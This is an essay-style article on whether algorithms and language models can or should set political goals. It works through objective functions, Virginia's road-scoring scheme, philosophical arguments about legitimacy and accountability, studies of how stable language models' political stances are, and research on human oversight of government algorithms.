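# Automated democracy: whether algorithms can or should set political goals

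## What it means to set a political goal

Automated democracy is a political order in which algorithms define public goals or make the decisions that define them. Governments already use algorithms for narrower tasks, such as ranking road projects for funding or identifying children at risk of maltreatment, but people have usually decided beforehand what those algorithms are for. The dispute over automated democracy is partly about whether an algorithm could decide what a society should aim for, and partly about whether it should be allowed to.

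In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), a report that UNESCO commissioned, the Spanish political philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues that a society's objectives should be defined by people who have democratic legitimacy and bear political and legal responsibility, not by algorithms. He warns that relying on AI for political decisions could lead to an automated form of democracy, in which humans have less autonomy over politics. He adds that people who use AI may believe that they make their own decisions when they are "merely following predetermined patterns". For these claims he cites a 2022 article by Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official, but the views in the report are his own rather than UNESCO's.

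These claims differ in kind. Whether people mistake patterns for choices is a psychological question that experiments can help answer. The slide into automated rule is a forecast. Who ought to define objectives is a moral and political question that experiments alone cannot settle. A person can accept one claim and reject the others. For example, a society could let a machine set its goals with every citizen fully aware of it.

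### Goals, means and scores

A political goal is an end that a political community adopts as binding on all its members, together with the weight it gives that end against others. A city that wants fast buses and clean air has not finished setting its goals until it has decided roughly how much bus speed it would give up for a given improvement in air quality. A means is a policy or instrument the community chooses to reach a goal it has already adopted.

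Innerarity (2025), in *Governance of Algorithms*, makes nearly the same distinction. He calls an issue political if only value judgements can resolve it, and technical if it concerns how to carry out aims already chosen, given what people know. His example is the system that assigns pupils to New York City's schools, which can satisfy as many family preferences as possible or aim for a balanced social mix in each school. There are good reasons for both, and deciding on the right compromise is itself a political matter.

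To put a goal into a form a computer can use, someone has to write an objective function, a formula that scores each option. An algorithm then searches for the option with the highest score. The simplest objective function is a weighted sum, which multiplies an option's result on each aim by a weight that sets how much that aim counts relative to the others, then adds up the products. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) point out in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that specifying such a function already involves value judgements, both in weighing the aims and in leaving some of them out.

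Most aims also need a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. Nobody can measure "a road system that works". Virginia's transport planners measure congestion relief by how many more people a road can carry and how many hours of delay it saves them, and they weight the two equally. Those are sensible proxies, but a planner who cared most about punctual buses would have picked something else.

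An optimising algorithm needs all this before it can start. It can search millions of options, far more than a committee could, but only because it can use a score to determine which of any two is better.

### Three bus plans

Suppose a city can fund one of three bus plans. Its engineers score each plan from 0 to 10, where higher is better, on travel time, access for poor districts and emissions. Nobody disputes the scores. The last three columns give each plan's total when one aim has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each.

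| Plan | Travel time | Access | Emissions | Total, 0.6 on travel time | Total, 0.6 on access | Total, 0.6 on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | **6.8** | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | **7.0** | 4.6 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5.2 | 5.6 | **7.2** |

Plan A's first total, for instance, is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.8. Each plan wins under one set of weights, although the facts are the same. Choosing the weights is therefore the political act here, because the totals then follow by arithmetic.

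Giving every aim equal weight is still a choice. It produces totals of about 5.3 for plan A, 5.7 for B and 6.0 for C, so plan C wins, and residents of the poor districts could fairly ask why equality between aims should decide the matter against them. A small change in the weights can also change the winner. If the city puts a weight w on travel time and splits the rest evenly, the totals are 3.5 + 5.5w for A, 6 − w for B and 7 − 3w for C. Plan C wins while w is below about 0.41, plan A wins above that, and plan B never wins. An official who raised the weight on travel time from 0.40 to 0.42 would appear to be making a minor technical adjustment, but the change would move the money from plan C to plan A.

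An algorithm can rule out some plans before anyone picks weights. A fourth plan that scored 4, 1 and 4 would lose to plan A on every aim, so it would lose under any weights, and the city can discard it. The plans that survive this test are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other available plan does better on one aim without doing worse on another. The *CONSENSUS Project* (2015), an attempt to bring public opinion into policy modelling, used this idea to narrow down policy options, and envisaged citizens exploring the remaining trade-offs and helping to weigh them. In the city's case A, B and C all survive, so the method doesn't settle the disagreement over which of them to choose.

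In Human Transit's *Basics*, the planner Jarrett Walker writes that a transit agency has to divide its service between ridership, which means carrying as many passengers as possible, and coverage, which means running some service everywhere. An agency might settle on 60 per cent for ridership and 40 per cent for coverage, but Walker says "there is no technical answer" to the question of how to divide it.

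A value can also enter as a constraint, a condition that every plan must meet, instead of a weight. If the city council requires a score of at least 4 on access, plan A drops out and plan B wins even with a weight of 0.6 on travel time. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that setting boundaries can be more robust than maximising a score when people disagree or act in bad faith. That may be right, though somebody must still choose the minimum score. Laufer and colleagues also describe a weakness of constraints, which is that an optimiser tends to do only the minimum they require. A private bus company that maximises profit, subject to a contract that guarantees some service to poor neighbourhoods, has the same two values in its model as a public agency that maximises access within a budget, but the two can provide those neighbourhoods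 with very different bus services.

How a rule applies priorities also matters. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways for agencies to allocate scarce resources such as housing: serving groups strictly in order of rank, or giving each group a weighted share. If there are 100 places for two groups of 100 people, strict ranking gives every place to the higher-ranked group, while weights of 60 and 40 give its members a 60 per cent chance of a place and members of the other group a 40 per cent chance. These weights apply to groups of people rather than to aims, but choosing between the two rules is no less political than choosing between the bus plans.

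### Where the score comes from

A score can come from a legislature, an official, a vendor, citizens' data, or the system's own judgement.

Virginia's legislature wrote part of a political goal into law. Under the Code of Virginia's *Statewide prioritization process for project selection*, the state must compare transport projects on at least congestion, economic development, accessibility, safety and environmental quality, relative to their cost. The legislators named these aims but left the weights to the Commonwealth Transportation Board, which may vary them between and within districts. In the board's current guide to the scheme, known as SMART SCALE, congestion has a weight of 45 per cent and safety 15 per cent in the big metropolitan areas of Northern Virginia and Hampton Roads. In most of the state's planning districts, congestion has a weight of 10 per cent and safety 40 per cent.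 The guide's sample project has a benefit of 1.33 under the metropolitan weights, before an adjustment for land use. Under the other set of weights, the same measurements give a benefit of 2.58, nearly double.

When Virginia's Commonwealth Transportation Board finished its first round of scoring in 2016, the Speaker of the state's House of Delegates credited the scheme with "ending the politicization" of transport spending. *SMART SCALE* (Schewel, 2026), a briefing by the state's deputy secretary of transportation, quotes him and lists freedom from behind-the-scenes deals among the scheme's strengths. The scheme may well have reduced such deals, but some of the politics moved into the formula. According to the board's *Revised SMART SCALE Policy as Acted upon by the Board* (2023), staff proposed turning land use into a multiplier and transferring its weight to safety and congestion. The board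 refused, dropped land use and redistributed the weight as it saw fit. The current guide includes land use again, as a multiplier.

Even rules that look purely administrative have some of this power. At the board's request, officials reran the latest round with every project's score unchanged but the order of spending from two funds reversed. By Schewel's count, that change alone gave funding to twelve projects and took it from five. The effect shouldn't be overstated, since about 95 per cent of the projects that localities had submitted fared the same under all the variants the officials tried.

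Officials can also supply the score themselves. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) proposes a way to do this openly, using the example of a service that predicts who will find work. An analyst asks the decision-makers which values they want to realize, such as getting as many people as possible into jobs or giving different groups equal chances, and how much each matters relative to the others. The analyst then drafts an objective and revises it with them until it matches their values closely enough.

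Things can go badly when officials don't discuss their goals publicly first. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, recounts how an algorithm produced British school grades after the pandemic stopped examinations. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. The algorithm put most weight on matching each school's grades from earlier years, as a proxy for how that year's pupils would have done. This penalised the best pupils at schools with poor records. Affluent private schools with small classes avoided the penalty because the algorithm excluded small classes.

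Coyle concludes from cases like this that political compromise often works by leaving aims unstated. I think this is the most awkward point for anyone who wants to automate policy. People who disagree about whether punishment is for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. An algorithm needs a precise objective, so automating the decision forces people to confront the disagreement that the compromise let them avoid. Some scholars welcome this. Coyle grants that it might eventually be healthy, but doubts that it would resolve the conflicts it exposes.

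A vendor's score comes built into its product. Laufer and colleagues discuss PredPol, commercial software that used past crime records to recommend where police should patrol. A police department that buys such software also adopts the vendor's idea of a good patrol, whether or not any elected official has examined it. Citizens' data could also supply the weights, if an algorithm inferred from people's behaviour how much they care about speed or clean air. Or a system could form its own judgement of the common good and score options by that, in which case no person would have chosen the weights.

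### From advice to decision

How much a community gives up also depends on what it lets the algorithm do with the score. The bus plans illustrate the four degrees of delegation.

An advisory algorithm estimates what each plan would do to journeys and emissions, and the council is free to use or ignore the estimates. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), which grew out of a study of child welfare, recommends roughly this arrangement, with several measures instead of a single number and suggestions instead of mandated outcomes. An algorithm can also predict what citizens want, by estimating how residents would weigh the three aims or which plan they would choose if asked. A ranking algorithm applies a set of weights to the options and lists them in order. An algorithm with the power to decide commits the money without waiting for the council,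 much as the British algorithm determined pupils' grades until the government abandoned the results after a few days of uproar.

A council that always funds the projects at the top of a ranked list has in practice handed over the decision, even if its rules leave the decision to the council. Virginia's board has departed from its own ranking. In the latest round, the Richmond district would have received $338.5 million under the scored list, but the board approved $389.0 million. The board can change the list by a vote, and people can then ask its members why they did.

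### What could make the result legitimate

Political scientists distinguish three reasons why citizens might have a duty to accept a decision. Input legitimacy comes from the people's say in the decision, through votes, representatives or direct participation. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the decision-making process, including whether it is open, fair and accountable. Output legitimacy comes from results that solve the community's problems.

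An algorithm that picked excellent bus plans would arguably have output legitimacy even if no citizen had ever seen its weights. Innerarity puts input legitimacy first. He holds that a democracy's decisions are legitimate because citizens authorised them, however well or badly the citizens chose. In *Let Siri or Alexa vote for us?* (2022), an article for the Italian newspaper la Repubblica, he also raises a problem for throughput legitimacy, arguing that systems which keep learning make the chain of accountability harder to trace because they no longer follow rules that someone programmed in advance.

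Five views of who or what should set political goals give these grounds different weight:

- People with a democratic mandate must set the goals and answer for them, and algorithms cannot do it in their place, on Innerarity's account because political questions are too ambiguous to compute.
- An AI that judges the common good better than people do should decide what is good for all.
- Algorithms should read a society's goals from the data that its citizens produce.
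- Citizens should vote on the goals and leave the means to machines.
- AI should help citizens to reach agreement on goals, which they then adopt themselves.

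## The argument that algorithms cannot set political goals

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), an article in AI & Society, Innerarity argues that algorithms are unable to set a society's political goals. Many other objections to automated democracy are moral ones, which accept that a machine could set these goals but hold that people shouldn't let it. Innerarity's objection is epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge. In his view, political decisions depend on something other than the kind of knowledge that machines process well. If he is right, better data and faster computers won't remove the obstacle, and both the people who hope for rule by algorithm and the people who fear it have overestimated the technology.

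### Innerarity's argument

Many public decisions need little politics, because people agree on the aim and the evidence shows how to reach it. Engineers can work out how strong a bridge must be once they know what will drive over it. Innerarity argues that politics begins where people disagree about the aim and the evidence does not settle what to do, but someone still has to decide.

Algorithms need a defined problem, with known options and a criterion of success. In his UNESCO report, Innerarity accepts that they are useful where data are plentiful and the options fall into two clear categories, but he thinks they do poorly where data are scarce or the situation is ambiguous. So the strictly political part of politics lacks what algorithms need.

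A government could still install an algorithm and obey it. Innerarity argues that this would be a bad substitution because the algorithm would replace political judgement without exercising any. It would optimise a criterion that nobody had debated. The "impossibility" in his title therefore refers only to an algorithm exercising political judgement, which is compatible with a government putting one in charge.

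In this argument, ambiguity differs from uncertainty. More data can reduce uncertainty about how many passengers a bus route will carry, but ambiguity remains when people have the same figures and still disagree about what is at stake. Closing a village's bus route might correct an inefficiency, or it might break a promise to people who moved there because of the bus, and the council can't use the passenger count to decide which description to act on. Innerarity (2024), in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*, describes politics as a conflict of interpretations of reality, in which people decide what the results should be more than they optimise them.

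Contingency means that things could be otherwise, and that a community can break with what it has done so far. Algorithms that predict from past records rely on the future resembling the past, which is why Innerarity calls them very conservative. An algorithm trained on elections in which only men could vote would have no women's votes to learn from, and nothing in the records would identify their absence as a fault.

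He also draws on the frame problem. In artificial intelligence, this was originally the logical problem of stating what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers widened it into the question of how any reasoner picks out what is relevant from everything it knows. Closing the bus route has no effect on the price of bread, but it may empty an evening class or leave a care worker unable to reach her patients. A council member who knows the village may think of the care worker unprompted. A program that scores travel time, access and emissions will not account for the effect on her unless someone has included it in one of those measures. Political disputes are often about the frame itself, as when the village and the treasury disagree about which effects should count.

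In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Catalan university UOC, Innerarity describes common sense as the ability to grasp a situation's context and cope with incomplete information. With machines, he says, "everything has to be spelled out for them". He gives the example of a Dutch algorithm that treated mistakes by migrants with poor Dutch as fraud, so the benefits system turned them down, whereas he says a human would have understood immediately.

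The argument allows for calculation in politics. Innerarity (2025), in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, points out that states were counting, classifying and standardising long before digital computers, and he cites the historian Jon Agar, who traces the computer's roots to public administration. Innerarity therefore draws the boundary within government. Algorithms may extend what bureaucracies have always done, but they don't replace the decision about what the bureaucracy is for.

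### No answer key for a good decision

Two German political scientists, König and Wenzelburger (2026), reached a similar conclusion from the way machine learning works. *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, which first appeared in 2020, uses credit scoring as an example. A lender has records of past loans, including which borrowers defaulted. Those outcomes are the ground truth, the correct answers against which the lender trains and tests the system. The system looks for patterns in borrowers' characteristics that best predict the outcomes, then applies them to new applicants.

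To train a system to make good political decisions in the same way, someone would need an archive of past decisions labelled good or bad. König and Wenzelburger argue that nobody could supply the labels. In a pluralist democracy, no one can claim to hold the one correct idea of what is best for the country. Many decisions also take from some citizens to give to others, so a decision that is good for one group is bad for another. On questions such as abortion or same-sex marriage, citizens may hold beliefs that allow little or no compromise.

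They consider the reply that almost everyone shares some aims, such as reducing crime, so perhaps a system could learn which policies achieve them and leave citizens satisfied. But citizens' opinions of a decision don't reliably reflect its effects. Robberies may fall sharply while many voters remain dissatisfied, because they haven't heard the news or because they identify with a party that is out of power. Some policies take years to work, and by then their effects are very hard to separate from everything else that has happened. People also change their minds about decisions they once applauded. A system trained on public satisfaction would therefore learn partly from party loyalty and misinformation.

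The remaining obstacle for algorithms is that political decisions are irregular. A company choosing investments can consult a long record of similar choices and express most of the results in money. Governments often face situations that are new in some way, and voters may judge the same measure differently when circumstances change. The harms of a policy can also be hard to quantify. Software that predicts where crime will happen might reduce both crime and civil liberty, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

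These obstacles aren't equally strong. The lack of labels is an obstacle in principle, while the loose link between policies and outcomes and the irregularity of political situations are matters of degree. Human politicians face those two problems as well, so a machine is no worse placed to deal with them. A minister can't easily tell whether her own policy reduced robberies, and König and Wenzelburger themselves concede that top-level political decisions are too rare and too varied for humans to learn from systematically.

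### Abortion law and employment policy

König and Wenzelburger think governments can use algorithms soundly under two conditions. The objectives must be relatively unambiguous and stable, so that nobody needs to reconsider them while the system is in use. The situations in which officials decide must also be highly regular, so that past cases are a guide to new ones.

Abortion law has no agreed objective to optimise, and evidence has little relevance to it, because people on opposite sides disagree about what the problem is. Employment policy comes closer to having one, because nearly everyone wants more people in work. A government would therefore have reason to take notice of strong evidence that raising taxes during a financial crisis will destroy jobs. But it would still have to decide who should benefit and how much of some other good, such as security, to give up for employment. Big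 economic decisions are also too rare and too different from one another to meet the condition of regularity.

Both conditions are more likely to hold once a democratic process has set the goal and officials are choosing how to reach it. The FDA, the American drug regulator, has piloted a system that searches adverse event reports for side effects of medicines already on the market. Some Danish municipalities use algorithms to predict where elderly residents will need help. New Zealand's government has listed more than 30 algorithms that its agencies use for tasks such as forecasting demand for services and identifying tax fraud.

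New Zealand's list also includes tools that estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes, and these are hard to sort. Such cases are frequent and fairly regular, but people disagree about what punishment is for, so the objective may be no more settled than in abortion law. König and Wenzelburger note that uncontested objectives may also become politicised again. As a small example, Virginia dropped land use from its road scoring and later brought it back in another form. Somebody has to keep checking whether people still agree on a goal, which also takes political judgement.

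Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee better policy either. König and Wenzelburger cite an information dashboard in Milan whose data could have improved the city's services. Politicians partly interfered with the dashboard before the 2015 Expo to make the city look good. A more capable algorithm wouldn't have solved this problem, because the fault lay with the people using the system.

### Two kinds of learning

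König and Wenzelburger's most far-reaching argument concerns machine learning. Engineers first choose a measure of performance. The system then produces an output, and the training procedure evaluates it against the measure and adjusts the system slightly. This cycle repeats, perhaps millions of times, but it never changes the measure.

Democracies also learn from experience, and sometimes they learn that they were pursuing the wrong goal. After people have lived under a law and critics have attacked it, a later parliament may abandon the law's purpose as well as its wording. König and Wenzelburger mention the change in gender roles over the past century. Many countries once barred women from certain jobs to protect them, and critics came to see the protection itself as an injustice. An algorithm set to optimise the original aim would have become steadily better at keeping women out of those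 jobs. For this reason, König and Wenzelburger hold that algorithms "simply have no place" in setting a society's goals and values.

Innerarity draws the same contrast and adds that the decision about what can be computed cannot itself be computed, a slogan he adapts from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. But the remark is about which problems a machine can solve, so it is at best an analogy for which problems a society should hand over to algorithms.

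A system can revise its own objective, but it needs a rule for telling a better objective from a worse one, and that rule becomes the objective it doesn't revise. Similarly, members of a parliament who change its goals rely on values they already have. The parliament differs in that other people can also challenge those values and replace the members who hold them. If so, the contrast depends more on who can reopen a question than on the nature of computation. A legislature that debates an algorithm's weights every year and changes them when it no longer trusts them is still learning democratically, even though a machine does the scoring.

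### What language models change

König and Wenzelburger wrote before conversational language models came into wide use. Innerarity's article came later, but it describes machines that apply if-then rules, sort cases into binary categories and need many examples to learn something. That description fits credit scores and fraud detectors reasonably well, but it fits the language models of 2025 and 2026 poorly.

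Developers train a language model to predict how text continues, using an enormous body of text, and then train it further to give the kind of answers they want. The model can work on a problem described incompletely in ordinary words, often with one example or none. Given the three bus plans, it can set out the village's best case, the treasury's reply and a compromise between them, and its answer may well mention the care worker. A current model would probably also infer that a migrant's benefit form came from somebody with weak Dutch, the inference that Innerarity said a human would make immediately. These models still miss things that matter and state falsehoods confidently. But it is no longer generally true that everything has to be spelled out for machines, and the frame problem is much less of a practical barrier than it was for programs built on explicit rules.

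The argument about objectives holds up better. Developers choose the training text and the ratings or written principles that determine which answers further training rewards. A language model therefore also has an objective function, although its users never see the formula. The ability to argue for every side gives a model no basis for choosing one. When it does choose, the choice reflects its training and the wording of the request, so if a community adopted the answer as its goal, both would have shaped that goal considerably.

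### How steady the answers are

Researchers can test how much the wording matters. If a model's answer to a political question changes when a clerk rephrases it, the clerk helps set the goal. A fair test has to vary the words without adding a new argument. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which examines models' values through role-played scenarios, therefore keeps each scenario's actors, stakes and decisions the same and changes only the wording.

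*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. The researchers asked about each issue by several methods, paraphrased the prompts, and took the majority answer for each method as the model's stance. The stance stayed the same under every method in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, while at least one method changed it in the other 98 (45 per cent). Prompts that introduced an opposing argument changed 45 stances, including 14 in one model and only one in another. Changing a stance in response to an argument can be a virtue, but it is less reassuring when the last person to write a prompt can change the stance of a body that sets public goals.

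Language also had a large effect. On seven issues involving countries with different languages, such as the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians, the researchers asked the question in both languages, and the stance reversed in 36.7 per cent of cases. They explain that a model relies more on the evidence and framings common in texts in the language it is using, which often favour one side's account. The effect should be strongest in disputes of this kind, so the figure probably overstates what would happen with a domestic question such as bus services. Still, a country with several official languages would have to decide which version of the question to use.

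*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a milder result. The researchers told models to answer as people of a particular ideology, in 14 languages, and plotted the answers on a political compass, a chart with one axis for economic views and another for social ones. Changing the language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but the ideologies usually kept the same positions relative to one another. A model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the chart than to the authoritarian right, whatever the language.

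The two results are compatible. An assigned ideology roughly specifies the position a model should take, so the compass study measures how well models follow that instruction across languages. It provides little evidence about which view they would adopt without the instruction. A model's average position over many questions can also stay nearly the same while its answer to one of them reverses.

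Studies of rewording within a single language also find that a model's particular answers can change while its general leanings stay the same. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote for or against Dutch and Norwegian parliamentary motions, and rephrased the request by reordering clauses or substituting synonyms. Smaller models occasionally switched their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, were highly stable. The models' overall political tendencies did not change.

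Larger models do not always hold steadier political positions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were generally steadier when only the order of the possible answers changed. Paraphrasing the questions moved the models' positions considerably more, and larger models no longer had a consistent advantage. Newer versions were not always steadier either. When the order changed, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had the best stability score, at 0.925, but the later Llama-3.3-70B, with the same number of parameters, scored below the 0.886 of Zephyr-7B-beta, a model a tenth of its size. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) also found that a model with 3 billion parameters passed its robustness check while one with 7 billion failed.

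All these named models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to what those systems would do. The pattern is more informative. Models tend to have recognisable leanings but are less dependable on any one question, and a political goal is an answer to one question. Pollsters have long known that people also answer differently when the wording changes. Parliaments deal with this problem by debating a text in public and then voting on that exact text.

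Even perfectly consistent answers would not show that citizens should accept a model's goals. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* found that the models it tested fell mainly in the left-libertarian part of the political compass. A model that gave left-libertarian answers under every wording and in every language would pass a test of consistency, but a conservative citizen would have no more reason than before to accept its goals.

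### If nobody has the correct answer

That citizen's complaint shows why two claims in this debate need separate treatment. The first is that machines lack the skill for politics because they can't read context, handle ambiguity or see what is relevant. Technical progress can overturn this claim and has already overturned part of it. The second is that contested political goals have no correct answer to learn, which would remain true however good machines became at learning.

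Some philosophers would reject the claim about correct answers, since they think that moral questions have true answers whether or not people agree on them. But König and Wenzelburger's argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody can check the answers by a method all sides accept. In that case, nobody can label the training data without taking a side. Some answers can still be wrong under this premise, such as the fourth bus plan, which did worse than plan A on every aim. König and Wenzelburger themselves say that a decision with majority support may not be good if it conflicts with basic rights.

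The two claims are also hard to reconcile. If questions about contested ends have no correct answer, humans can't be better than machines at finding one. Their advantage must lie elsewhere, perhaps in working out terms that opponents can accept. The argument about ground truth doesn't show that a machine couldn't acquire that political skill.

The lack of a correct answer doesn't stop a machine from setting political goals either. Parliaments set goals without one, and a lottery could too. But the argument does remove one reason for giving the job to a machine or to human experts, namely that they would get the answer right. Economists can estimate what a tax would do to employment, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how much lost leisure or how large a rise in prices people should accept for more employment. There is no correct answer for a majority of voters to find either,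 so the argument needs a further premise to support giving the job to the people.

Innerarity says that people in a democracy start out not knowing what a good decision would be, distrust anyone who claims to know, and set up procedures for learning together. He also holds that popular authorisation makes decisions legitimate. Together, these views give laypeople the final word over experts. König and Wenzelburger also appeal to procedure. They argue that people who disagree about ends can still agree on rules for choosing among them, provided that the rules leave everyone equally free to take part and allow later majorities to reverse earlier decisions. Both arguments rest on the idea that citizens have an equal claim to decide, which is an attractive moral idea but not one that any fact about computation establishes.

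In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether the public or experts should choose the values that guide AI systems, given that reasonable people disagree about values. Leaving the choice to experts might be wrong because it gives some people illegitimate authority over others, or because it leads to illegitimate coercion. They find the argument from coercion more promising, but it works only if four things are true. The values built into a system must be able to coerce its users, and that coercion must be illegitimate. A democratic procedure must be able to justify the coercion, and rule by experts must have no other way to avoid the wrong.

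It is easier to show that governments coerce people than that chatbots do. A user can often close a chatbot and try another, but a citizen who rejects the state's goals still has to pay for them and obey the laws that serve them. The last two conditions are harder to show. A defender of democratic goal-setting has to explain why losing a vote gives the minority a reason to comply, and why a careful explanation from an expert panel or a machine would not give them an equally good reason.

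## The argument that goals must be set by people who answer for them

People who lose a vote can still question the winners, campaign against them and help to remove them at the next election. This gives them a reason to comply that a careful explanation from an expert panel or a machine cannot, because they have no such power over either. According to the argument from accountability, this is why even an algorithm with excellent political judgement should not set a society's goals if nobody can hold it to account.

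### From voters to officials

A resident who dislikes the city's choice of bus plan still pays for it through her taxes. Whoever makes the choice has power over her and needs a right to use it, and picking a good plan doesn't confer that right. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power exercised through algorithms must aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and be held by people with the authority to use it. A hacker who broke into the council's computers and imposed an excellent bus plan would serve a good end, but without a legitimate procedure or the authority to decide.

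In a parliamentary democracy, authority comes from voters, who elect a parliament. The parliament supports a government, whose ministers direct officials. Kaare Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) describes this as a chain of delegation, with accountability running in the opposite direction. At every link, the people who delegated a task can demand reasons from those who carry it out, and can usually replace them. A minister can discipline an official, parliament can bring down the government, and voters can vote out their members of parliament.

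Mark Bovens (2007), a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. An actor is accountable when it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose the council closes the village's bus route. Residents summon the councillor in charge of transport to a public meeting, where she explains the decision. They find her figures unconvincing and vote her out the next year. If an algorithm with the final say had closed the route, officials could publish its scores or switch it off, but it would have no career, liberty or reputation to lose. Officials could also ask a language model for a fluent defence of the closure, though the text might not describe what produced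 the decision. Human justifications are often inaccurate too, but residents can hold the councillor responsible for misleading them as well as for closing the route.

Even if a model is easy to retrain, somebody has to decide when its goals need correcting. Someone who cares only about better decisions might reply that punishment doesn't matter, because engineers can retrain a bad model in a week, while a bad politician may stay in office for years. That is a fair point about means, but with goals, whoever can judge them to be bad and retrain the model accordingly has the real power over them. If people hold that power, they should answer for the goals, and if nobody holds it, the community has no way to correct them.

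Democracies give binding powers to some unelected bodies. The British government sets an inflation target and leaves the Bank of England to choose the interest rate, which fits the argument well. The European Central Bank fits it less well, because the EU treaties require it to keep prices stable, but the bank itself decided that this means 2 per cent inflation. Still, its president has to answer questions in the European Parliament, and governments could rewrite the treaties, though that would be hard. An algorithm could have a similar position under a mandate that people wrote and could change, but it would need people in charge who answer for it.

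### Systems that keep learning

Innerarity worries that systems that keep learning make this chain hard to follow. If a benefits office uses a fixed rule to select claims for checking, an auditor can find the rule, the official who wrote it and the minister who approved it. A learning system derives its rule from past cases and revises it as new ones arrive. By June it may select claims it would have ignored in January, although nobody decided on the change.

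A commentary for TRT World raises the question of which version an auditor or a judge would then examine: last month's, last week's or the one running that morning. Another problem arises if the office learns mainly from the claims it has investigated. The earlier version selected those claims, so its mistakes can influence what the later version learns.

In *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) named the problem that arises when a machine causes harm and no one can be blamed for it. He argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it will do, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible for its behaviour. Nobody can sensibly hold the machine responsible either.

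Governments can avoid some of this. Developers of language models usually fix a model's parameters before they release it, then replace it with a new version later. An agency can store each version and record which one handled each case, and a legislature can forbid systems that change between audits. These measures do not explain why a model reached a particular result, but they give the auditor a stable version to examine. The head of an agency that buys a constantly changing system without keeping records can therefore answer for that choice.

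### Whether a minister can answer for a machine

This suggests a reply to the whole argument. Ministers already answer for thousands of officials they have never met and for technical work they don't understand. If a minister adopts an algorithm, parliament can hold her answerable for everything it does, whether or not she foresaw it. Lazar observes that relations between a person and a bot have so far amounted to relations between people, including those who design or deploy the bot, though he allows that generative AI may change this. The responsibility gap then looks much smaller, because even if the minister isn't to blame for a particular error, she chose to run the system. Having to answer for all its errors also gives her a reason to refuse a system she can't control.

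The rejoinder is that a minister who neither understands nor controls a system is responsible for it in name only. She might resign over something she could not have foreseen or stopped, but parliament would learn little from her resignation, and her successor would inherit the same system. Besides carrying out instructions, officials can warn a minister that a policy is going wrong, refuse an unlawful order, talk to a member of parliament or testify to an inquiry. If a system replaces them, fewer people are left who might do these things.

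A minister's responsibility for an automated system is at least partly real if she can find out what the system is doing and change it, and if her parliament will act when she doesn't. She can't inspect individual cases herself, so she depends on the people who work with the system to notice its mistakes.

### Do human overseers catch the mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Overseers often miss an algorithm's errors, and when they override it they can make the decision worse. Green argued that the policies also do harm, because they make it easier to justify a faulty system and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto front-line staff.

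*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) supports much of this. It reports an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Some of them may therefore have been pursuing a different goal from the one the experimenters had in mind, which is a different failing from overlooking an error.

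In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) randomly varied whether a judge in a real court received an algorithm's assessment of the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another crime. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate.

Some overseers do catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although they didn't know about the fault. They could check a score against their own information, such as what the caller had told them.

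*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) also casts doubt on the idea that people simply defer to computers. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a person or a machine. Civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern, perhaps because the publicity had made them more careful.

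Oversight therefore seems to work better when the overseer has information that the system lacks. This is less reassuring when the problem is the system's goal rather than a factual error. A hotline worker who has heard a caller describe a healthy child can see that a high risk score looks wrong. But if the score gives too little weight to false alarms relative to missed abuse, no single call will reveal it. These studies test how people handle errors and bias in particular decisions, and they provide very little evidence on whether an official would notice that the system was pursuing the wrong goal.

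### Albania's AI minister

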